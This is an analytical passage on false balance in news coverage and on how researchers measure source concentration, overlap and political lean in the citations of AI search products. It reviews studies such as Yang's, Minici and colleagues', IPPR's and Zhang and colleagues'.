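*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often 386 prominent contrarians, who dispute the consensus on climate change, and the 386 most-cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 online and print articles. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the scientists' 17,530. In 30 mainstream outlets, the totals were almost equal, at 2,482 for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists. When the comparison included only contrarians who had published research in the field and an equal number of the most-cited scientists, the scientists were ahead by 38% in the mainstream outlets.

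These numbers are weak evidence of false balance. Petersen and colleagues found the contrarians through a sceptics' conference, a sceptics' report and a website that profiles people it accuses of spreading climate disinformation, so the group includes politicians and business people who seek publicity. They chose the scientists for their citations, and many highly cited scientists rarely talk to reporters. In an *Addendum* (2020), they acknowledge that it would be tautological merely to show that the contrarians are more visible. They also explain that they counted every mention of a name whatever the context, which means that an article debunking a contrarian adds to that contrarian's visibility.

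The gap between 49% and 1% is more informative because both figures come from the same people and the same counting rule. Contrarians got their advantage from smaller sites and blogs. Newspaper readers may rarely see those pages, but a model that searches the open web can retrieve them as easily as a newspaper article.

A story can also mislead by never mentioning that experts agree. In *Are Experts (News)Worthy?*, Merkley (2020) examined American coverage of ten scientific and economic issues with a clear expert consensus. According to The Journalist's Resource, the issues included vaccination, nuclear power and genetically modified food, and the sample was nearly 300,000 articles and transcripts from newspapers, television and the Associated Press, going back to 1980. Merkley found that mentions of expert agreement were extremely rare. The abstract of his dissertation, *When experts talk,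 does anyone listen?*, adds that the few mentions typically came amid claims and counterclaims by polarizing politicians. A researcher looking only for scientists quoted on opposing sides would find nothing wrong with most of these stories, yet readers would learn the parties' positions without learning that experts agree.

### What paired experts do to readers

Researchers have tested whether false balance misleads readers, which content analysis can't show, by giving different people different versions of an article. In an experiment on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, Dixon and Clarke (2013) compared an article that gave only the dominant expert view with one that also reported claims of a link. According to Koehler's summary of this and related studies, readers of the balanced version thought that experts disagreed more and were less certain. Rice and colleagues add that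 perceived disagreement among scientists explained the readers' own uncertainty, at least statistically.

Other results are mixed. In a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee, adding a comment from a dissenting scientist did not reliably change readers' sense of how certain the science was, but mentioning other studies with opposite results did. Jensen and Hurley found in 2012 that conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and decreased it on another.

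The readers in these experiments also had little information besides the article. Someone who knows nothing about vaccines and reads two opposing claims can reasonably infer that experts disagree. Koehler set out to run a harder test of whether the effect persists when readers know exactly how many experts hold each view.

In his first three studies, participants estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had liked and five that had divided them. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. One group also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. This group distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three studies, even though they already knew how many critics were on each side. The effect was largest in the third study,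 where participants had to rate each excerpt before giving their estimate, which forced them to pay attention to it. Excerpt readers in that study gave the films critics had liked an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 89 among people who had seen only the counts.

Koehler then repeated the test with the economists' panel. He recruited 402 Americans online, showed each one of four economic statements with the percentages for and against, and analysed the answers of 393. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side. The comments substantially lowered perceived agreement on the two statements that most economists accepted, but barely changed it on the two that divided them. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the two widely accepted statements to guide government policy. The order of the percentages and comments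 made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

These effects are modest. In the economics study, the difference in how the comments affected the two kinds of statement explained about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement not explained by other factors. In the first two film studies, the result only just reached statistical significance. But Koehler made the effect hard to find by showing participants an exact tally of experts next to the quotations, which few news stories do. He asked about films and economics rather than science, and about what experts think rather than what participants themselves believed. The results are good evidence that pairing opposing experts can distort how much agreement people see, but they provide little evidence of how much it changes people's own views on vaccines or the climate.

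In an earlier Inkstain post, Fleck doubted that balanced coverage had misled Americans much about the climate, because polls repeatedly showed strong public acceptance that greenhouse gases were changing it. Koehler cites later polls in which a substantial part of the public did not believe in man-made warming. Both findings can be true, and neither shows how much of the remaining doubt came from the news.

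### Why stating the balance may not be enough

The obvious remedy is to quote both sides and then say where most experts stand. Dunwoody proposed this as "weight-of-evidence" reporting, and the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted versions of it. Earlier experiments that Koehler reviews found that saying where most experts stand reduces the effect of false balance, and Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When fairness is flawed*, studied such statements in coverage of climate change. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, randomly assigned 1,048 people to four conditions and found that a consensus message inside a news article raised perceived agreement among scientists about as well as the message on its own. But they didn't test whether the message would work as well next to a quotation from a dissenter.

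Koehler's participants had better information than a sentence of this kind provides, and the quotations still affected them. One reason he suggests is that people are bad at allowing for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalized from him to other guards, even when they knew that the interviewer had picked him because he was unusually cruel. A dissenting economist may have the same effect on readers who know that only 2% of the panel agrees with him.

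Two quotations also suggest two camps, and people who divide a question into two sides tend to shift their estimates towards an even split. Or the conflict may leave readers generally uncertain, and they then attribute that uncertainty to the experts. Koehler thinks it less likely that the quotations diluted the useful numbers with irrelevant material, because two typical reviews without a conflict between them didn't have the same clear effect. His studies can't show which of the other explanations is right, and more than one may be.

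Wording and presentation also matter. In an experiment by Kortenkamp and Basten, describing a dissenter as one of the few who disagree didn't fully correct the impression left by false balance. Dixon and colleagues found that numbers did more to protect readers' beliefs about vaccines when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. This fits the idea that one person on each side is easier to picture than a percentage. Koehler suggests quoting experts in proportion to their numbers, which would show the imbalance instead of only stating it. That would be clumsy in a short article, where four quotations can't reproduce a split of 93 to 2, so in practice it may mean summarizing the majority's evidence at length and giving the dissent a sentence.

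Readers can also understand that experts agree without being persuaded. In a survey experiment, Merkley found that people who distrust intellectuals were less persuaded by messages of expert agreement, particularly after reading anti-elite rhetoric. For them, a better description of the consensus might correct their beliefs about what experts think without changing their own opinions.

### Who decides that a question is settled

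A commentary on PsyPost argues that an idea should get less public attention as it fails to win agreement among experts. But someone has to decide whether the experts agree, and that person can decide too early or get it wrong. A reporter who gives both sides equal space at least avoids leaving out a view that turns out to be right.

The origin of COVID-19 is the best recent case for this objection. In February 2020, weeks after the outbreak became public, 27 scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin in a statement in *The Lancet*. In March, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. The *Washington Post* called a senator's remarks about a possible laboratory origin a debunked conspiracy theory, and withdrew the terms "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" in 2021. For several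 months that year, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that natural spillover and an accidental release from a laboratory both remained viable, and called for a proper investigation.

In June 2025, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization reported that the available evidence on the origin of COVID-19 favoured spillover from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not shared. The scientists who spoke up in early 2020 may well have been right about the origin, but newsrooms were wrong to treat the question as closed.

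The usual reply is that due weight can change with the evidence. A writer in spring 2020 could fairly have reported that the virologists who had commented mostly favoured a natural origin, that nobody had found the animal source, and that outsiders had not been able to investigate the laboratory. The writer could also have separated deliberate engineering from the accidental escape of a natural virus, which are different claims with different evidence. This requires checking what the agreement is based on, not giving each side equal space. The agreement on the virus's origin was based on a few weeks of work and a few dozen signatures, while the agreement on warming is based on decades of measurements and repeated assessments, in which the IPCC became more confident as the evidence came in.

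This reply is mostly convincing, but revision depends on someone continuing to investigate. Once reporters have labelled a view a conspiracy theory, they have little reason to call the people who hold it, and new evidence for it may take longer to reach the public. That is a reason to mention a minority view that is still in contention and explain why it gets little space. However, Koehler's experiments show that readers may come away with an exaggerated idea of the dissent even when they know how small it is. That risk is worth taking for a view about a virus that scientists have studied for three months, but it is much harder to justify for the claim that humans have nothing to do with global warming.

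Revising an account is also harder on the web than in a newspaper, because the old version stays online. A search for the origin of COVID-19 can still return articles from 2020 that call the laboratory hypothesis debunked. A model that counts each of these articles against the hypothesis without checking its date gives the hypothesis the same weight that newsrooms did before much evidence was available.

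## How source concentration and diversity are measured

An audit of a model's citations starts with a count of how many times the model cited each website. Source concentration is the degree to which a few sites receive most of the citations. Researchers have several ways to reduce these counts to a single number, and which of two systems ranks as more concentrated can depend on the method.

Two hypothetical systems each make 100 citations. System A cites six sites, one of them 40 times, another 20 times and the other four 10 times each. System B cites 62 sites, two of them 20 times each and the other 60 once each.

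| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites cited | 6 | 62 |
| Top-two share | 60% | 40% |
| HHI | 2,400 | 860 |
| Effective number of sources | 4.2 | 11.6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.37 |

A is the more concentrated system on every row except the last.

### Measures of concentration

The top-k share is the percentage of citations that go to the k most-cited sites, or s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ with the shares in descending order. It is easy to understand, but the choice of k is arbitrary, and the result doesn't depend on how citations are split within the top group or outside it. A system that cited one site 59 times and 41 others once each would have the same top-two share as A.

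The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every site's percentage share of citations, s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². It reaches 10,000 when one site has all the citations. A has one site with 40%, one with 20% and four with 10% each, so its HHI is 1,600 + 400 + 4 × 100 = 2,400. B has two sites with 20% each and 60 with 1% each, so its HHI is 400 + 400 + 60 × 1 = 860. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the chance that two citations drawn at random (putting the first one back) lead to the same site, which is 24% for A and 8.6% for B.

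Squaring makes the largest shares count most. B's sixty minor sites hold 60% of its citations but contribute only 60 of its 860 points, so the HHI is a poor guide to how small outlets are doing. But a researcher who has only the largest shares can closely estimate the full HHI. Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, did this for four AI tools, using each tool's ten most-cited news brands in a study by the British think tank IPPR. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that an average of 34% of each tool's journalistic citations in that study went to a single brand. A 34% share alone adds 1,156 points to the HHI.

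Competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers, and the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Five equal firms would score 2,000, above the threshold, and six would score 1,667, below it. But regulators chose that threshold to predict harm to competition, not to readers. The threshold also makes little sense for a single answer, because an answer with five citations can't score below 2,000.

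The effective number of sources is 10,000 divided by the HHI. It is the number of equally cited sites that would produce the same HHI, so A's six sites are about as concentrated as 4.2 equally cited ones. This is easier to picture than an HHI of 2,400, but it is just as insensitive to small sites. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) instead calculates an effective number of news topics from Shannon entropy, which gives small shares more influence. With that formula, A would have 5 effective sources and B about 30, so effective numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

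The Gini coefficient comes from research on income inequality. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calculates it for citations as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

where n is the number of sites cited, xᵢ is the number of citations to site i, and m is the average number per site. In words, it is the average gap between two sites (pairing each site with itself as well) divided by twice the average. In A the average gap is 10 and the average site has 16.7 citations, which gives 10 / 33.3 = 0.30. In B the figures are 1.19 and 1.61, which gives 0.37.

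B gets the higher Gini because the coefficient measures only how unevenly citations are spread across the cited sites, not the number of sites. B's many single citations lower its average to 1.6 per site, so a site with 20 citations has more than twelve times the average. A's top site has 40 citations but only 2.4 times the average. If B dropped its sixty minor sites and cited the remaining two equally, its Gini would fall to 0 while its HHI rose to about 5,000. But a longer tail doesn't always raise the Gini. With ten minor sites instead of sixty, B's Gini would be higher, at 0.63, and adding more minor sites would lower it because more of the sites would have equal counts. Yang found a reversal of this kind between Google's and Perplexity's models.

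Using a common list of sites would fix this. If A's six sites are among B's 62, and the 56 that A never cited count as zeros, A's Gini rises to 0.93 while B's stays at 0.37. Without such a list, the Gini is hard to compare across studies, because audits with more questions usually find more sites with a single citation.

All of these measures also depend on whether the researcher pools the answers. If a model answers ten questions using a single, different site for each, its pooled HHI is 1,000, but the answer each user receives has an HHI of 10,000.

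### Overlap between two systems

Two systems can be equally concentrated but cite entirely different sites. Jaccard similarity measures how much their sites overlap. It is the number of sites both systems cite divided by the number at least one cites, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two systems' sets of sites. It ranges from 0 for no shared sites to 1 for identical sets. If one system cites six sites and the other cites those six plus 56 more, the Jaccard similarity is 6 / 62, or about 0.10.

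Jaccard takes no account of how often each site appears. Cosine similarity does:

cos = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' citations to site i. If A's two favourite sites are also B's two favourites, the cosine is 0.86. If A's six sites are all in B's tail, it is 0.07. The Jaccard similarity is 0.10 both times. The cosine has the opposite weakness, because one or two heavily cited sites can make two systems look alike when they have little else in common. Papers also use cosine similarity to compare the meaning of two answers, which is a different quantity from the overlap in their sources.

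When two lists differ in length, the difference limits how high their Jaccard similarity can be. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found 443 sites in the Chinese search engine Baidu's AI overviews and 2,843 in Google's for the same Chinese queries. The two shared 103 sites, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. Even if Google had cited all of Baidu's sites, the similarity would have been only 0.16.

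A low overlap may also be partly due to chance. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated German-language prompts about phone plans, running shoes, laptops and house sales up to ten times on four AI search products. When a product answered the same prompt again within 24 hours, its average Jaccard similarity with itself was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. Chance could therefore explain some of the low overlap (11 to 18%) that Grossman and colleagues found between Google's products, although real differences surely explain some of it too. But chance variation depends heavily on the set-up. Minici and colleagues got a median of 0.8 when they repeated news queries to GPT-4o-Mini, so an audit should measure each system's overlap with itself before comparing it with another.

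### What a count of websites misses

One company may own several sites. Li and colleagues counted Baidu's encyclopedia, its question-and-answer service and its publishing platform as separate sources, and warn that grouping sites by company could change their results. As in a merger, combining shares a and b adds 2ab to the HHI. If one company owned A's top two sites, grouping them would raise the HHI by 2 × 40 × 20 = 1,600, to 4,000. A would then have 2.5 effective owners, compared with 4.2 effective sources.

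Separately owned sites often carry the same report. Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*, compared 247,161 Dutch news articles from 2014 with everything the national news agency ANP had released that year. They counted an article as based on agency copy if its wording closely matched a release from the same day or the two days before. By this test, 48.4% of all the articles and about 68% of the online ones were based on ANP copy. *De Telegraaf*, one of the largest newspapers, never credited the agency, so a search for ANP's name would have missed the copies there. In a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) links 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication (the resale of articles).

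Text matching misses thoroughly rewritten stories. Pew Research Center's *How News Happens* (2010) instead measured how many items contained new information, following six local stories through Baltimore's media for a week in 2009. It found none in 83% of the items. Two outlets did almost all the reporting behind 78 pieces on juvenile justice. When the state transit agency dropped a plan to put listening devices on buses, 10 of the 14 local stories about the plan appeared afterwards and still described it as under consideration, so a model that counted those ten as confirmation would have been confident in a false claim.

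The important count here is of independent origins, meaning separate acts of reporting, measurement or analysis rather than copies or rewrites of someone else's. For example, hours after a plane crash, one agency reporter might quote an unnamed official who blames an engine. The agency posts the story, five newspapers print it, two websites rewrite it, a blogger links to one of the newspapers, and an encyclopedia entry cites another. If a model cites each of these ten pages once, counting by page gives ten effective sources, an HHI of 1,000 and a Gini of 0, while counting by origin gives one source and an HHI of 10,000.

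*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this idea into a test. An automated judge traces each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for the claim, and the answer passes if it has at least two different roots. Two reporters who gather facts separately at the same event count as independent. That is sensible, but the count depends on the claim. Two reporters at a press conference can independently confirm that an official blamed the engine, but not that the engine failed.

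Even independent reports may all express the same view. Ten economists who each analyse their own data could all conclude that a minimum wage rise reduced employment, while a single newspaper may publish columns on both sides. To count the views an answer covers, a researcher has to read the pages and code the views in them, as Bennett's coders did for Nicaragua.

### Scoring sources for leaning and reliability

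Audits of whether a model favours left-leaning, right-leaning or unreliable outlets usually borrow an existing rating of each outlet. Yang used audience-based scores, derived from more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers had matched to American voter records. The scores run from −1 for sites that mostly Democrats share to +1 for sites that mostly Republicans share, and Yang called anything below −0.33 left-leaning and anything above 0.33 right-leaning. This method doesn't require anyone to judge an outlet's content, and the creators of the scores found that they agreed well with other ratings. But who shares a site is only indirect evidence of what it publishes. In Yang's data, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning, while the *New York Times* and CNN are in the center. The labels for Sina and RBC reflect their American audience on Twitter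 and are close to meaningless as descriptions of their politics at home.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a private website, rates outlets' content on a seven-step scale from far left to extreme right and grades their factual reporting from very low to very high. It defines left and right by American politics, and critics object that its ratings depend on the judgement of a small team. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists as raters, gives sites points for practices such as correcting errors and disclosing their owners. These practices are easier to check than political leaning, but a site can follow them and still get a particular subject wrong. American conservatives accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-wing outlets, which the company denies.

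Wikipedia's list of perennial sources records what its editors concluded about outlets they had repeatedly argued over. The labels include "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". The arguments are public, so readers can check the reasons for a label. But the editors are self-selected volunteers deciding what to cite in an encyclopedia, and conservatives make the same complaint about them as about NewsGuard. Many outlets also have no entry.

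The choice of rating can reverse a result. Minici and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outlets were slightly less factual than those in Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check, but more reliable according to Wikipedia's list. Differences in coverage may partly explain this. Their statistics suggest that Media Bias/Fact Check rated about 4,700 of some 5,450 results, and Wikipedia's list only about 3,050.

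To avoid depending on one rater, Yang used a quality score that other researchers had built from several, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Combining ratings averages out the raters' individual quirks but not the ones they share. The raters may also not be independent, since the score includes the Iffy index of unreliable sources, which draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's judgements.

A rating of a whole outlet also hides differences between its pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that 35 of the 78 *Times of India* pages it checked showed signs of AI-generated text. A single score for the newspaper would not distinguish those pages from the rest. AI-generated text isn't necessarily unreliable, however, and detectors make mistakes.

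If raters consider more right-wing than left-wing outlets unreliable, a model that avoids outlets rated unreliable will cite left-wing outlets more often. Whether this is political bias or good sourcing depends on the accuracy of the reliability ratings, which the critics dispute.

### Skewed compared with what?

Yang found that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all cited left-leaning news outlets far more often than right-leaning ones. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned to the right of Google News. The two studies used different ratings, models and questions. They also used different baselines, so both results could be true even of a single system. Yang measured lean from the middle of a scale, while Minici and colleagues measured it relative to Google News.

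The midpoint is a poor baseline because there is no reason to expect news on a given topic to be evenly divided around it. If 80% of the articles on a topic come from left-leaning outlets, a model that gives those outlets 80% of its citations has matched the available coverage, while one that gives them 50% has favoured the right, perhaps for a good reason.

Ordinary search results for the same queries, on the same day and from the same place, are a better baseline for measuring what an AI product adds to search. They aren't neutral either, since search engines favor some outlets over others. If the logs include every page the model retrieved, comparing the cited pages with the retrieved ones isolates the choice the model made after searching. All published coverage of the question is a broader baseline but harder to assemble, because the auditor has to decide which outlets to include and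 whether an agency story carried by fifty of them counts once or fifty times.

A mismatched baseline can by itself create a difference in measured concentration. Nielsen compared the HHI of the four AI tools with figures for British news audiences in 2017, and found the tools far more concentrated than direct visits, search or social media. The 2017 figures came mostly from tracking what real people read, while the 2026 figures for the AI tools came from 100 invented queries. Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. Repeating the 100 queries in ordinary search would show how much of the gap comes from the tools.

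The mix of views in search results or in the available coverage is not a standard for due weight. For example, if ordinary search results on the causes of global warming give contrarians too much space, a model that matches the outlets and leanings in those results could do the same.

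## Audits of deployed systems: which sources they cite

To audit a deployed system, researchers put questions to a commercial product, or collect the answers it gave to real users, and count the sources. Most audits of AI search date from 2025 and 2026. Nearly all count only the pages an answer cites, because outsiders usually can't see the other pages the product retrieved.

### Concentration

AI Search Arena is a website where people ask a question, get answers from two search models and can vote for the better one. Yang used 24,069 of these conversations from March to May 2025, with answers from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 websites. Yang analysed the 9% of citations that went to news outlets.

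| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | Indiatimes, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Top-20 share | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

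OpenAI's models relied on a few outlets far more than Google's or Perplexity's did. Reuters and the Associated Press received 35% of OpenAI's news citations. Summing the squares of the percentage shares that Yang lists gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 800 for OpenAI and less than 130 for each of the others. These values are equivalent to about 12 equally cited outlets for OpenAI and at least 75 for Google or Perplexity. The Gini coefficients, 0.83 for OpenAI and 0.77 for Perplexity, understate this gap.

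Google has a higher top-20 share than Perplexity, but Perplexity has a higher Gini coefficient. Yang attributes this to Perplexity citing many outlets only rarely, so its higher Gini doesn't mean its users saw a narrower selection of news.

Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, Minici and colleagues used prompts they had written themselves to ask GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics. They also searched Google News for the same topics. About half of the topics came from ProCon.org's list of controversial issues. Minici and colleagues last revised their paper in May 2026, a year after collecting the data.

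Google News returned an average of 19.8 outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. The models returned fewer articles than Google News, with Gemini returning only about half as many, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this. According to the abstract, the models in general divided attention among outlets less evenly than Google News, but in the results this difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o-Mini.

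A larger comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It put 55,936 queries from summer 2025 to Google, Bing and six AI products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. All six AI products had lower Gini coefficients than the two search engines, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them, and for ChatGPT only against Google. Of all the websites found, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI answers and search engine results.

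The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Minici and colleagues counted the outlets cited within each topic for explicit news requests, and compared the results with a service designed to show news from many outlets. Zhang and colleagues pooled every kind of website over tens of thousands of queries, mostly about subjects such as entertainment, society and sport. Only about 4% of their queries came from a set of controversial questions. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that Gemini and Grok differ from the search engines partly because they cite so little. Gemini cited no website in 38% of its answers, and Grok cited none in 82%.

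The AI answers cited an average of 3.4 websites each, compared with 7.3 on the first page of search results.

Citations were most concentrated in a British test described in IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). It put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and collected more than 2,500 links. The *Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Gemini also used the *Guardian* most, in 53% of its answers. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, especially for AI Overviews, which appeared for only 61 of the queries.

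Nielsen used these results for the HHI comparison with British news audiences in 2017, with the caveat that the data aren't like for like. The results are also much more concentrated than Yang's. The top brand's average share of 34% alone adds more to the HHI than all the news outlets that OpenAI's models cited in Yang's data combined. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. IPPR asked about British news, while Yang's users lived in many countries and asked about everything from software to sport. If a model gave readers in each country most of their news from one outlet, but a different outlet for each country, its citations would look only moderately concentrated in a worldwide sample.

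### Blocks and licences

ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC, as IPPR says in the title of its release. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, and ChatGPT, which never cited it, appears to be complying, so the difference isn't evidence that ChatGPT prefers the other outlets. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers, even though the BBC had threatened to sue it the year before.

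Google's Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the queries where an overview appeared. This difference is more likely to come from the rules on which pages each product may use than from how the models rate the BBC. IPPR attributes the BBC's absence partly to those rules being unclear.

Licences work in the other direction, and some of the outlets that did well have them, including the *Guardian*, which has an agreement with OpenAI. To test whether such deals matter, Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships. GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. Because the comparison is between systems, the partners' general prominence can't easily explain the difference.

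This still does not show that OpenAI favors its partners. A licence may let ChatGPT fetch pages that a publisher withholds from other companies, so the partner's advantage could come from access. Comparing partners with similar outlets that leave their pages open to every crawler would help separate the two explanations.

A licence also doesn't guarantee prominence. The *Guardian* announced its partnership in February 2025 but received only 0.6% of the OpenAI models' news citations in Yang's data from that spring. Minici and colleagues found that the models gave it less prominence than Google News did. By the time of IPPR's test, it was ChatGPT's top source. IPPR's British questions must explain some of that rise, but changes to the product may have contributed too.

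### Political leaning

In Yang's data, the ratio of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets was about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and 48 to 1 for OpenAI. These ratios are less dramatic than they sound because most citations went to outlets that Yang classified as center. These made up 85% of OpenAI's news citations and roughly three quarters of the others'. (The paper's text seems to have exchanged the center figures for Google and Perplexity, since its percentages add up to 100 only if they are swapped back.)

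Minici and colleagues placed GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the right of Google News, and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly to its left. For the two companies that both studies cover, they agree with Yang that OpenAI's models are to the right of Google's. The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they use different baselines.

*The News with ChatGPT* (Jaidka and Furniturewala, 2025) compared 592,008 articles that Google News and a search tool built on GPT-4o retrieved for more than 80,000 political queries. According to Yang's summary, the tool had a left-leaning bias, but a slightly smaller one than Google News.

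The choice of baseline can change whether AI products are placed on the left or the right, even when the same kind of rating is used. Zhang and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, as Minici and colleagues did, but measured from the midpoint of its scale. Every system they tested, including Google and Bing, came out left of center. The same kind of rating had placed two models on the right when the baseline was Google News.

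The questions and models also differ. Users in Yang's study mostly asked about subjects that aren't inherently political, such as technology and entertainment, while Minici and colleagues asked for news about wars, elections and public controversies. Yang's study included no Claude models, so it can't be used to check the finding about Claude. Its OpenAI results combine several models, any of which may behave differently from GPT-4o-Mini.

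Minici and colleagues tested whether models adjust their sources to the reader by telling them that the reader was left- or right-wing, along with combinations of age, sex and wealth. None of these descriptions significantly changed the findings, including those on the sources' political leaning. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a model will give conservatives and liberals separate news, but it also means that any political lean in a product's sources reaches all its users.

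None of these studies shows whether the lean is a fault or a by-product of avoiding outlets with low quality ratings, which the models in Yang's study rarely cited. To find out, an auditor would have to compare how often models cite left- and right-leaning outlets that have the same quality rating and covered the same story.

### Official bodies and local news

Newsroom research suggested that official pages might displace local reporting in AI answers. The most direct evidence so far comes from a British study of October 2026, described in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026). The company Searchable asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Mode and AI Overviews 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing, roads and council decisions. The 30,000 prompts produced 244,725 citations.

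ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news sources for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime. *Wales Online*, in 18th place, was the only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources.

Searchable sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, so it benefits if publishers fear they are disappearing from them. Waugh reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%. The 21.2% and the 0.9% can't both be the local share of the same answers, so at least one must refer to a narrower set of questions or citations. But even the higher figure is well below 81.3%, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on which one is right.

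A council's website is a good source on when a road will reopen, but the council is a party to any dispute over whether it wasted money on the road. The study's categories don't separate these two kinds of question. Its counts of cited pages also don't show whether a suitable local article was among the search results, or whether the newspaper let ChatGPT read it. The study therefore finds the outcome we would expect from newsroom research, but doesn't show that the model chose it.

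MHP Group (2026), a communications agency, found a similar pattern in answers to questions about British local politics. The government's website, Gov.uk, was cited most often (2,641 times), followed by the *Guardian* (953) and Parliament's website (912). But ChatGPT cited Gov.uk about six times as often as Gemini or Claude did.

Of the three models that Minici and colleagues tested in the American study, with data from 2025, Claude gave the most prominence to government and civil-society sites, such as those of the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Human Rights Watch. GPT-4o-Mini stuck most closely to news outlets, as instructed. In Britain in 2026, however, ChatGPT was the model that favoured official sources most. The two studies used different questions and model versions, so there is no good reason to treat a preference for official sources as a fixed trait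 of one company's models.

### Sources and claims

Minici and colleagues argue that fewer outlets may mean fewer viewpoints, since each outlet typically has its own editorial perspective. That is plausible for columns and editorials but doubtful for much of the news, because many outlets carry the same news agency stories.

An answer can also be narrow even when its sources are diverse. Suppose one model answers the minimum wage question by citing six websites that all describe one study that found job losses. Another model cites a single review that covers that study and several others that found no effect. The second answer has fewer sources but more claims. To measure the diversity of claims, an auditor would have to split each answer into separate factual claims, group the ones that mean the same thing, and count the groups. The auditor could then apply the same concentration formulas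 to claims instead of websites. Yang, Minici and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all counted websites.

The Canadian study *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) shows how easily claims can become separated from their sources. It used 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven news organizations. Four inexpensive models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) searched the web and answered questions about the articles' subjects. The basic version of each question was one that an ordinary reader might ask, and it didn't mention the article or its publisher.

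Gemini's answers to these questions included at least some of the article's distinctive reporting 81% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude, 59% for Grok and 54% for ChatGPT. Most of these answers included only part of that reporting, in the model's own words. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model coded the answers, though a second model's coding mostly matched.

The publishers received much less credit. On average, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, with a range from 29% for ChatGPT to 69% for Gemini. ChatGPT included a link in more than 90% of its answers, but often to Wikipedia, an international agency or an American outlet. The models named the outlet that had published the original article in only 1 to 16% of answers. They were able to name it, and did so in 74 to 97% of answers when the question mentioned the outlet and asked for sources.

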